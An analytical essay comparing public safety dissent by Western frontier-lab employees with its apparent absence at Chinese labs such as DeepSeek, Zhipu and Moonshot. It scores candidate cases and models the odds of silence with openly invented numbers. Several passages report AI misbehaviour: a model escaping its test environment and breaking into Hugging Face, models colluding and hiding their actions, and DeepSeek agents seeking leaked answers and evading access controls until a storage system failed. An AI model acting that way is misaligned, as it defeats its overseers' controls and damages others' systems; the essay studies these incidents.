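# Why no public safety dissent has come from inside Chinese frontier AI labs

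## Safety dissent at Western labs, and the Chinese companies compared with them

Frontier AI labs are the companies and institutes that train general-purpose AI models at or near the state of the art. The best-known Western ones are OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind, based in London. Chinese frontier labs include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot. The chief executives of the three Western labs have said that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Extinction is the extreme case of catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

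Since 2024, some employees of the Western labs have gone further than their bosses by signing open letters, resigning publicly and accusing their employers of risking people's lives. As of early December 2026, nobody has pointed to a clear equivalent from inside a Chinese lab.

Staff at Chinese labs may have voiced no safety concerns publicly because they are not very worried. They may instead be worried and keeping it to themselves, in which case the rest of the world is missing a warning from some of the few people who see these systems before release.

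### What counts as public safety dissent

Executives, professors and investors talk about the dangers of AI all the time, so a loose definition would find dissent everywhere. Public safety dissent here means a statement that meets four conditions:

1. The speaker is a current or former employee of a frontier AI lab.
2. The statement is public.
3. It concerns catastrophic risk.
4. It criticises the conduct of the employer or of the industry.

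A case that meets only some of the conditions is a near miss. A university professor who warns about extinction does not count, because professors are not insiders. A worried memo to the board does not count unless it becomes public. Complaints about fraud, bias, job losses or long hours can be brave and important, but they are not safety dissent. A chief executive who calls AI dangerous while presenting his own company as the careful one does not count either, because he has not criticised anyone.

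### The Western record

In June 2024 thirteen people, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees, signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the OpenAI signatories withheld their names, including four who still worked there. The dangers the signatories listed included loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. They also wrote that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid proper oversight.

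Their demands, though, were mostly about speech. Until a few weeks earlier, departing OpenAI staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. The signatories wanted AI companies to stop using such agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous channel to boards, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and promise not to punish staff who went public after other routes had failed.

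Two years later, on 28 July 2026, a far larger group of employees from several labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The signatories wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They argued that no company or country can easily slow down alone. Without calling for a pause, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately controlling the pace of frontier AI development.

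The week before the employees' appeal, an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) described the break-in as the trigger for the appeal in *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a plain-text copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day it appeared, is the best record of who signed. Of its 1,134 signatories, 867 (76%) gave their names and 267 gave only their employer. Anthropic accounted for 533, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, and the other 18 came from elsewhere. The total had risen above 1,200 a day later, according to Nolan (2026) in *More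 than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and to 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026).

The petition easily meets the conditions for dissent about insiders, publicity and subject, but it only weakly meets the one about criticism. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it from their company accounts, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For most signatories, this was tolerated speech, which carries little risk for an employee, rather than costly speech, which puts a job, money, reputation or liberty at risk. Meta's staff were in a more awkward position because Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the thinking behind the petition on the same day, as 虎嗅网 reported.

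Some of the personal comments under the statement do amount to dissent. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," which Scholz said make catastrophe much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to build things smarter than humans with no known way to control them. Other comments were much milder. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, supported having the tools but wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors carried on.

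The copied list includes nobody at a Chinese lab, named or anonymous. Some signatories, including Zhao, studied in China but work for American companies. The copy leaves out the roughly 190 people who signed over the next few days. Two days after publication, when the list had 1,273 signatories, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) named ten of their employers, none of them Chinese.

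This is weaker evidence than it looks. The petition was addressed to the US government, so it would be odd for an engineer in Hangzhou or Beijing to sign it, whatever he thinks about extinction. Turnout was also tiny outside four American companies. Mistral, the leading French lab, has only one entry in the copy, an anonymous one, and no one has drawn conclusions from that about why French researchers are silent.

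The resignations of September 2026 are much clearer cases.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years making models more capable, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, by working on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote on X that both companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. He had moved to Anthropic looking for a more cautious employer and has now left the AI industry, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026).

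Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems' goals match people's), then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Hubinger was agreeing with an accusation against his own employer, and he was not resigning.

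On 11 September, Joe Benton explained why he had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier. Coxon's resignation had made him want to say more. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argued that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and said that many of his former colleagues were terrified by the systems they were building. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report safety incidents under stricter rules and let independent assessors check their safety plans. He was moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates risks from AI systems.

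Josh Engels made the same move from Google DeepMind, where he had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he had enjoyed the job and had turned down offers from OpenAI and Anthropic. He objected that companies are pursuing recursive self-improvement although nobody knows how to make systems safe enough for it. He cited recent reports of models colluding, hacking into companies and hiding what they had done. He thought none of these incidents was especially dangerous by itself, but that together they showed current systems are not ready. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) quotes him warning of "immense harm" within five years.

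Bilal Chughtai, who also worked on safety at DeepMind, followed on 14 September. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reported his view that time could be running out. He called on companies to slow their race, accept more transparency and coordinate on a pace that society can absorb. He was still optimistic that safe development is possible, and his next job is meant to help with it. His LinkedIn profile lists his employer as BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety.

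All four meet every condition of the definition. Coxon, Engels and Chughtai had also signed the July petition while still in their jobs, before they dissented more strongly.

Chinese news sites covered these events quickly, so staff at Chinese labs did not need a foreign source to learn what their Western counterparts were doing. Huxiu reported the petition the next morning, Beijing time. Phoenix, a large Chinese-language news site, covered Chughtai's warning within a day in 凤凰网科技's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), roughly "Another researcher issues a resignation warning; former Google employee: AI could kill everyone".

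### The Chinese companies

At the end of 2026, the strongest Chinese models are some months behind the strongest American ones. China leads in open-weight models, whose developers release the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change the model. Of the seven companies that matter most for the comparison, four are young firms that do little except AI and three are internet giants.

**DeepSeek**, in Hangzhou, is the Chinese lab best known abroad. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and its technical papers credit only about 200 people. It releases the weights of its main models, including R1, which in January 2025 came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time and set off a fall in American technology shares.

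**Moonshot** is a private company in Beijing that makes the Kimi models. It has released the weights of its leading models since mid-2025. Yang Zhilin founded the company in 2023, and Alibaba and Tencent have invested in it. It had around 300 employees in 2025.

**Zhipu**, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and has taken money from local-government funds. It reported just under 900 employees in 2025 and went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its main GLM models have open weights.

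**MiniMax**, a Shanghai company, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange a day after Zhipu. It had fewer than 400 employees in 2025. It releases the weights of its main language models and sells video and companion apps.

**Alibaba's Qwen team** is part of an e-commerce and cloud company with more than 100,000 employees and shares listed in New York and Hong Kong. The team has released open-weight models in almost every size, and developers around the world build on them, but Alibaba has kept some of the most capable Qwen models closed.

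**ByteDance**, the private company that created TikTok, has roughly 150,000 employees. Its AI division, Seed, builds the models behind Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, and keeps most of its best models closed.

**Tencent**, which owns the messaging app WeChat, has more than 100,000 employees and is listed in Hong Kong. Its Hunyuan models, some of which have open weights, were behind the other companies' models in 2025. That year it hired Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, to help it catch up.

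The comparison should account for the companies' different sizes. More Anthropic employees signed the petition on its first day than either Moonshot or MiniMax employed in total in 2025. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are enormous, but most of their employees sell advertising, run warehouses or maintain apps, and have no inside knowledge of a frontier model.

### Five explanations

There are five main possible explanations for why no one at these companies has done what Coxon did. Several could be true at once, and the mix may differ between a 200-person lab and an internet giant.

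1. **Less worry.** Staff at Chinese labs think catastrophic risk is smaller or further off than their Western counterparts do.
2. **Political risk.** Staff are worried, but expect trouble from the authorities if they say so in public.
3. **Careers and workplaces.** Speaking out would cost people their prospects, and there are few organisations like METR or BlueDot Impact for them to move to.
4. **National development and rivalry.** Staff see their work as helping China catch up with the United States, and public criticism as a gift to the other side.
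5. **Other channels.** Concern does exist, and people take it to universities, company leaders and the state instead of the public.

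## Is the silence real? Checking the cases that come closest

All five explanations depend on the silence being real. If somebody at a Chinese lab has spoken out where foreign readers rarely look, the question is instead why so few people heard about it.

The best published support for the silence comes from the Chinese outlet Huxiu. On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation, it published *AI末日论吵翻美国，中国为何静悄悄？* (2026), which asked why China was so quiet while Americans fought over AI doom. The article said that no so-called whistleblowers (吹哨人) had appeared among employees of Chinese AI companies, and attributed this to China handling AI risk through administrative procedure instead of public argument. A business journalist working in Chinese is much better placed to notice dissent than a foreigner relying on translation software.

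There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on this claim. Elsewhere, the same article says only that resignations like Coxon's are rare in China, which leaves room for a case or two. Whistleblowing is also narrower than dissent. It means disclosing wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public, and people can dissent without disclosing anything, as Hubinger did when he agreed with Coxon.

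So it is worth checking the statements that come closest against the four conditions for public safety dissent.

### Liu Shengyu's essay

The nearest thing to a Chinese Coxon, at least in readership, is Liu Shengyu, an engineer who studied computer science at Peking University and joined DeepSeek in April 2025. He writes kernels, the small programs that make a chip do a model's heaviest calculations quickly. He had just delivered the main attention kernel for DeepSeek V4.1. (Attention is the step in which a model works out which parts of a text bear on one another.)

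Liu posted an essay on his personal WeChat account just after midnight on 14 September 2026, China time. Its title translates roughly as "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". Long's *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏*, which reprinted the essay, reports that it drew more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and reached the top of the trending list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

Most of the essay is about losing a craft. Liu expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He expected to still have a job, but as a "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks by themselves) instead of doing the work he loves. He compared himself to a master knitter who can still knit better than the neighbours once everyone owns a machine, but has lost the quiet afternoons by the window.

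He also worried that students who can get a perfect assignment out of an AI for pennies may never learn to build systems, and that a bad engineer with a good AI can produce bad code several times faster than before. He asked whether power would come to matter more than skill or intelligence. He wondered whether AI would be able to improve itself within a few years, though he did not call that dangerous.

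Liu was leading up to a question about his own job when he wrote that humans have never hesitated when it comes to destroying themselves, a line that sounds a lot like Coxon. He asked why he should work so hard on kernels when better kernels mean faster progress in AI, and so an earlier end to his own usefulness.

Part of Liu's answer was that he enjoys the work. Speeding up a kernel gives him the thrill a gamer gets from beating a personal record, and he is proud when his code outruns the chip maker's own. The more important reason was competition. If he slacked off or even sabotaged a training run, other companies' models would still improve and replace him. He concluded, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too" (translated by Zhang, 2026, in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). Benton had also blamed competition, but as a reason to leave Anthropic rather than to keep working.

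Near the end of the essay, Liu wrote that society might drift towards one of two extremes, communism or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*. Under communism, higher productivity would make everyone better off. In the *Cyberpunk* world, a few technology companies would control most resources, and a tiny minority would have the best AI while everyone else had much weaker versions. Moving up would require the strongest AI, which only people at the top would have.

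He asked readers to guess which future they would get if Anthropic held the most advanced AI forever. He trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply AI openly and cheaply to everyone. Anthropic worried him most. He compared its getting there first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, though he admitted he was exaggerating a little. He said he had stayed at DeepSeek because it releases powerful, affordable models openly, which might move the world a little away from the *Cyberpunk* end.

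Liu also censored himself openly. While describing the communist future, he broke off with "let's stop here; I'm worried this won't clear the censors otherwise," in Zhang's translation. But the subject he dropped was communism, and he apparently felt free to talk about arms races, self-destruction and Hitler.

Liu clearly meets the conditions about insiders and publicity. He also meets the one about criticism, because he attacked two leading companies by name and described the whole industry as caught in a destructive race. He doesn't meet the condition about subject, because he feared lost work, shoddy software and a few companies owning everything, rather than mass death or AI slipping out of human control. Someone who counts a permanent AI-powered oligarchy as a catastrophe could reasonably call the essay safety dissent. Even then, the dissent would be aimed at American labs, and Liu praised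 his own.

Liu does not seem to have suffered much for the essay. The post was still up on 18 September, and DeepSeek had neither backed him nor asked him to take it down, according to Zhang, who found the reception largely supportive. Some of the coverage supported him too. An article by the news site Guancha, republished by NetEase as *DeepSeek算子负责人长文引爆网络，《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》是在反击Anthropic吗* (2026), quoted a comment that Chinese models had begun to hit back at Anthropic, and that an engineer had done so instead of the PR department. Yicai Global's *Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year* (2026) did not mention Anthropic and treated the essay as a story about programmers' jobs.

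Liu was uneasy about the reaction. In a second post on 15 September, he wrote that he had wanted to say goodbye to the years when he wrote code by hand, not to express fear of unemployment or contrast DeepSeek's openness with Anthropic's unpopularity.

The essay was therefore tolerated speech. It shows that a named DeepSeek engineer can publish gloomy opinions about AI to a huge Chinese audience without having them taken down for at least several days. It is very little evidence of what would have happened if he had written the same things about DeepSeek.

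### DeepSeek speaking for itself

Ten months earlier, on 7 November 2025, another DeepSeek researcher, Chen Deli, used the word "whistle-blowers" while speaking at the government-organised World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) described this as the company's first public appearance in almost a year and reported that Chen was pessimistic about AI's future impact on humanity.

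That sounds promising, but his argument was mostly about employment. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) sets out the three stages he described:

- **The next three to five years.** People and AI enjoy a honeymoon, and technology companies should act as "evangelists" who spread the benefits.
- **Five to ten years out.** AI starts replacing workers, and companies should be "whistle-blowers" who tell the public which jobs are at risk and which skills are losing value.
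- **Ten to twenty years out.** AI may do so much human work that it destabilises society, and companies should become "guardians" who keep people safe and help rebuild the social order.

Chen also said that AI differs from earlier inventions because it could become an independent intelligence and surpass ours, and he denied being alarmist. Those remarks come close to a warning about catastrophic risk, and might have become one had he said more. But he didn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. By "whistle-blowers" he meant companies giving the public career advice, which is nearly the opposite of an employee exposing a company.

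He was also there on DeepSeek's behalf. The founders of the other five companies on the panel came in person, while Liang Wenfeng sent Chen. Chen's remarks are evidence that DeepSeek was willing to have a representative sound worried in front of officials, not that an employee broke ranks.

The next candidate is a recent DeepSeek paper that Liang co-authored. In October 2026 the columnist Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that the paper "bluntly warns that agent behavior can be 'untrustworthy'". She did not give its title, but it is probably *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which lists Liang last among about 130 authors.

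The paper describes the system in which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and one unit of the system handles about three million sandboxes a day. Huang and colleagues list seven features of this work that shaped the design. The sixth is "Agent execution is untrustworthy", meaning that agents may damage files, use up resources or interfere with other jobs on the same machines.

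The authors report that agents looked for leaked answers instead of solving their tasks. After the engineers tightened access, one agent tried to get around the new controls and corrupted a storage system so badly that it shut down. Other agents crashed machines through ordinary mistakes. The authors conclude that no single mechanism can prevent all such behaviour, and that their access controls solve only part of the problem.

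This is a milder version of the behaviour that alarmed Engels, and DeepSeek's engineers described it as a problem for access controls. They worried about invalid test results and broken servers. The paper never criticises DeepSeek for building agents or for doing so too fast, so it fails the criteria for both subject and criticism. Thorbecke was right that the company knows its agents misbehave, but calling the paper a blunt warning overstates one line in a list of engineering constraints.

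### Complaints from people who say they are insiders

The case closest in spirit to Western dissent is a reader's comment, which is also the hardest case to verify. In May 2026 Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, published an admiring account of his visits to Chinese labs, *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, on Interconnects. In the comments, one reader identified themselves as "someone currently working at one of the labs you mentioned".

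The Interconnects commenter thought Lambert had been too kind, because rivalry between Chinese labs was real and people had probably hidden it from a visitor. The more serious objection was to Lambert's praise of China's engineering culture. The commenter agreed that this culture helps labs move fast but doubted that it was enough for building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. That would take people "mature enough to take responsibility for intelligence", along with thinking that draws on science, society, politics and morality. The commenter wrote that, in practice, a pure engineering mindset and "power" often overwhelm those broader perspectives.

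This is real criticism of the Chinese AI industry on a subject close to safety, but the commenter never said what would go wrong if immature people built superintelligence. There is also no proof that the commenter worked at a lab. Lambert mentioned a long list of companies, some of them American, and the commenter did not say which one it was, although the remark about hiding things from a visitor suggests a Chinese one.

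A complaint unrelated to safety is a useful comparison for these cases. If Chinese AI staff never criticised their employers in public about anything, we could not infer anything specific to extinction from their silence about it.

Employees of Chinese AI labs do seem to accuse their employers publicly, at least occasionally. In July 2025 a group or person calling itself HonestAGI published an analysis on GitHub, a site where developers share code, alleging that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models by further training a Qwen model from Alibaba. Huawei's AI research division, Noah's Ark Lab, denied it the next day, saying it had developed the model independently, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied* (2025). An anonymous GitHub post by a self-described Huawei employee then alleged that the company had used other developers' models to catch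 up with rivals such as DeepSeek, according to Inside Telecom's *Huawei Asserts AI Models' Domestic Following Whistleblower*.

If the author really worked at Huawei, someone on a Chinese AI team publicly accused a very powerful employer of copying. This makes it harder to believe that Chinese AI staff never speak out. But it is only one unverified post, and it was anonymous or pseudonymous. Accusing an employer of copying may also carry different risks from accusing it of endangering humanity.

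### How the cases score

| Case | Insider | Public | About catastrophic risk | Criticises employer or industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Shengyu's essay, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No: jobs, skills and concentrated power | Yes: mainly Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Chen Deli's remarks, November 2025 | Yes | Yes | Barely: mostly jobs, with a mention of human safety | No |
| DeepSeek's agent paper, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | No: broken systems and invalid results | No |
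| Comment under Lambert's report, 2026 | Unverified | Yes | Partly: responsibility for superintelligence, but no stated catastrophe | Yes: the Chinese AI industry |
| Pangu post, July 2025 (comparison case) | Unverified | Yes | No: copying | Yes: Huawei |

Nobody in the table both describes a catastrophe and blames a company or the industry for making it more likely. The commenter would perhaps have qualified with one more sentence and proof of employment. Liu was further from qualifying than the excitement about his essay suggests, because he didn't describe a catastrophe.

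These five cases are the ones that surfaced. They cannot show that nothing else is out there.

### How to look for a case that nobody has reported

A good search would start with people, because a dissenter might not use any of the expected keywords. Technical papers supply names, and comparing the author lists of successive papers gives a rough idea of who has left. Former employees deserve special attention because Coxon, Benton, Engels and Chughtai all made their strongest criticisms as they left or afterwards. People who have moved from a Chinese lab to a job in Singapore, London or California may find it easier still to talk. The search should cover each name in Chinese characters as well as the Latin alphabet, because many different Chinese names look identical once romanised.

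Searching by keyword still helps, but translating English keywords is not enough. Thorbecke cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has argued that Westerners underestimate Chinese work on recursive self-improvement partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. A worried engineer might also use different terms. Useful Chinese keywords include 失控 (loss of control), 对齐 (alignment), 离职 (leaving a job) and 吹哨人 (whistleblower).

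Chinese writers also disguise sensitive words. In Long's copy of Liu's essay, Anthropic's name appears once as "An****pic", and asterisks replace a character in both "Hitler" and "atomic bomb". An exact search for any of those words could miss the passage that made the essay famous.

Where to search matters as much as which terms to search for. WeChat accounts, Zhihu and Weibo are the obvious Chinese places to look, but the Huawei accusation appeared on GitHub, and the criticism of engineering culture appeared in the comments under an American newsletter. Comment sections are tedious to search, but someone might use them to see how criticism is received without starting a scandal.

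Some material has also been deleted. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from GitHub but survived in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Copies can also be incomplete. Liu's aside about the censors is in Zhang's translation but not in Long's reprint, so someone who read only the reprint would not know that he had mentioned them. Under Lambert's post, one reader said that a popular WeChat article about his trip "got banned", and another could not open the link. These comments are weak evidence of censorship but a good reason to save a page on the day it is found.

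The search would need to cover October to December 2026 separately, because Huxiu's observation dates from 23 September, only 15 days after Coxon resigned. Benton took three days to follow him in public, but an engineer in Beijing with a mortgage and unvested shares might reasonably take three months.

Finally, we should check that the search finds the cases we already know about. If it misses Liu's essay, which more than 100,000 people read, or the Pangu post, its failure to find safety dissent is very weak evidence that there was none.

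### How confidently to say "none"

It is reasonable to be confident that no prominent case had occurred by late September 2026, because journalists would have been eager to report one. iNews24's *中 딥시크 개발자 "엔트로픽 AI 장악은 히틀러가 원폭 선점하는 격"* (2026) brought Liu's essay to Korean readers within two days, even though the essay was about kernels and criticized Anthropic only briefly near the end. A named DeepSeek researcher accusing DeepSeek of risking everyone's lives would have been a much bigger story. Such an accusation could have escaped notice only if it had disappeared almost immediately.

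The claim of silence is less certain for October to early December, because it rests only on the lack of any widely reported case. No systematic search or later observation like Huxiu's supports it for those months. A big story would probably still have come out, but a smaller one might have been missed.

No clear case of someone at a Chinese lab publicly dissenting over catastrophic risk has come to wide attention, though saying that nobody has ever done so would be too strong for any period. The difference from the United States and Britain, where four researchers met every condition within a single week in September, is still striking enough to need explaining.

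A search from outside China would miss a lot that falls short of a scandal. It would miss a post that a platform removed within the hour and nobody saved, or a critical answer at a university talk that nobody recorded. It would also miss complaints in private WeChat groups and on company message boards, which would not count as public dissent but would show that people were worried. The hardest case to find would be an engineer who resigned over safety, told a few friends why, and gave everyone else another reason.

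## How much silence should be expected

Most people who worry about what their employer is doing never say so in public, in any industry or country. Before looking for causes specific to China, it helps to estimate how many public dissenters its labs would be expected to have produced by now. The silence is very strange if that number is a dozen, but there may be little to explain if it is less than one.

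### From danger to dissent

A lab employee must get through five steps before anyone can count them as a dissenter. Coxon is a good example because he and seven other former lab employees told New York Magazine why they had left. Huxiu summarised the interviews for Chinese readers on 6 October 2026.

1. **Noticing a risk.** Coxon said the job felt at first like any other mathematical research, and he could leave the big questions to other people. That changed when he saw what the next round of models was supposed to be able to do.
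2. **Worrying about it.** He came to fear that a coming generation of models would have research ideas as good as his own, and that people would lose their grip on the process.
3. **Thinking that speaking would help.** He decided to leave after a conversation about Anthropic's plans for the next year, in which some people had given up on regulation or international cooperation arriving in time. He then used his resignation to urge other researchers to call for different conditions, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.
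4. **Accepting the cost.** Leaving a lab means losing pay, shares, colleagues and early knowledge of what is coming. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, remembered another researcher telling him that he was nothing now and asking who would protect him.
5. **Being heard.** Coxon found an enormous audience. Fortune (2026) pointed out that earlier departures had less effect, even though Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks.

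The five explanations for the Chinese silence apply at different steps on the way to speaking out. If staff at Chinese labs worry less, they drop out at noticing a problem or worrying about it. An engineer who spends all day making chips run faster, for example, may never see a model misbehave. National rivalry affects whether people think speaking out would help, because they may expect it to benefit mainly an American competitor. So does the availability of other channels, since a worried employee may think it more useful to talk to the boss or a ministry than to the public.

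Going to the boss first is normal in the West too. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually raise a concern informally several times, then try an official channel, and approach the media only when that fails. Kokotajlo tried to change OpenAI from within, and said its leaders were very good at listening to everyone, agreeing and then doing nothing. So a lab might have no public dissenters because its managers fix the problems, or because its staff are still waiting for them to.

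Career pressure, workplace pressure and political risk all discourage people from speaking out. Those who do speak out may still go unheard if a platform deletes their posts for political reasons.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose that Chinese frontier labs have 3,000 employees between them who know enough about the models to count as insiders. This number is invented, like the percentages below, though it is not absurd: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax had roughly 1,800 people in 2025, and the three internet giants have model teams of their own. The expected number of dissenters, E, is then:

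E = staff × share worried × share of the worried who speak

If people decide independently whether to speak, the chance that nobody does is about e^(−E), where E is the expected number of people who speak and e is roughly 2.718. Each person speaks with some small probability p, which is the share of people who are worried multiplied by the share of the worried who speak. The chance that all N people stay quiet is therefore (1 − p)^N, which is almost exactly e^(−Np) when p is small, and Np is equal to E.

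| Invented scenario | Staff | Worried | Worried who speak | E | Chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many worry and some speak | 3,000 | 20% | 2% | 12 | About 1 in 160,000 |
| Few worry and some speak | 3,000 | 1% | 2% | 0.6 | 55% |
| Many worry and few dare speak | 3,000 | 20% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 55% |

Two scenarios give a 55% chance of silence: a relaxed workforce in which only 30 people are worried, and a frightened one in which 600 are worried but almost all of them keep it to themselves. Because silence is equally likely in both, it isn't evidence for one over the other. Someone who starts out thinking the frightened workforce is twice as likely as the relaxed one should still think so after hearing nothing.

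Silence is strong evidence against the scenario in which many people worry and some speak. But even in that scenario, a small company could easily be silent. With 200 staff and the same percentages, E is only 0.8, and the chance of silence is 45%. DeepSeek's silence alone would therefore need no explanation, though the silence of seven companies might.

For censorship after the fact to explain the silence on its own, platforms would have to hide 19 of every 20 dissenters from the outside world, which would reduce 12 dissenters to 0.6 visible ones.

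The weakest assumption is that people decide independently, since Benton spoke partly because Coxon had. If each person who speaks first prompts three others to follow, dissenters come in groups of four. An E of 12 then means an average of three groups, and the chance of silence rises from about 1 in 160,000 to e^(−3), or 5%. In a country with no dissenters, one person speaking out may be enough to produce several.

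### Tolerated speech and costly speech

How many worried people speak depends heavily on what they risk by speaking. The July petition is a poor baseline for resignations like Coxon's, because OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. Senior staff have since continued to voice concerns that their employers tolerate. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. An OpenAI engineer who repeated this would have been agreeing with a superior.

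Far fewer lab employees signed an earlier statement that their leaders had not signed. In October 2025 a broad coalition called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and scientific consensus that it would be safe. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, lists six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI among the signatories, but nobody from the leadership of any of the three. The July 2026 statement, which leaders did sign, drew 1,054 signatures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in a day.

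The difference is seventyfold, but the bosses' approval doesn't explain all of it. A ban is a much bigger demand than tools for slowing down, the petition came out a week after the Hugging Face break-in, and the institute may have missed some signatories in 2025. Still, anyone who takes the 1,054 as the normal level of Western outspokenness will expect far too much from China.

Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, signed the 2025 statement, which should have made it safer for his employees to sign. The institute names no other signatory from Zhipu, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. It found none at Meta, xAI or Mistral either.

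Speaking out is riskier when the employer may retaliate. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed he could lose his vested equity, which he eventually kept. Meta has been tougher on Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir. An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach.

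Some cases fall in between. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, also backed Coxon in public. Writing in a personal capacity, he said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees are more concerned. He said the companies keep building it anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. This is dissent by a current employee, but his chief executive had signed the petition, and someone who wrote the same post at Meta might face much worse consequences.

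Comparing the two kinds of speech gives a rough idea of how many worried people take the riskier step. Between the petition and early October, at least seven people who were at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google that summer publicly criticised their employer or the industry under their own names. They were Coxon, Benton, Hubinger, Marks, Engels, Chughtai and David Robinson, who had led work on OpenAI's framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Robinson wrote in The Atlantic that frontier labs should run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where an ordinary human mistake cannot lead to disaster, but that he and his colleagues had rushed from one release to the next.

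Seven people spoke out, compared with 1,054 petition signatures, a ratio of about 0.7%. The share of worried people who speak out could be lower, because many worried people never signed the petition, or higher, because some signatories were not very worried.

At a rate of 0.7%, silence from the invented Chinese workforce of 3,000 is surprising only if many of its members are worried. If 20% were worried, E would be 4.2 and the chance of silence would be 1.5%. If 5% were worried, E would be about 1 and the chance would be 35%. These figures cover only about ten weeks, though probably the most eventful ten weeks in the history of safety dissent.

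### Quiet labs outside China

Another way to set expectations is to count dissenters at other companies. The table includes people whose statements meet the four conditions for public safety dissent, and lists each under the lab they worked for when they spoke, or the one they had most recently left. It omits comments under the July petition. The sizes are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| Developer | Known dissenters | Rough number of staff |
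|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 to 14 | Thousands |
| Anthropic | 5 | Thousands |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | Thousands |
| xAI | 1 borderline case | About a thousand or more |
| Meta | None recorded by June 2026 | Tens of thousands |
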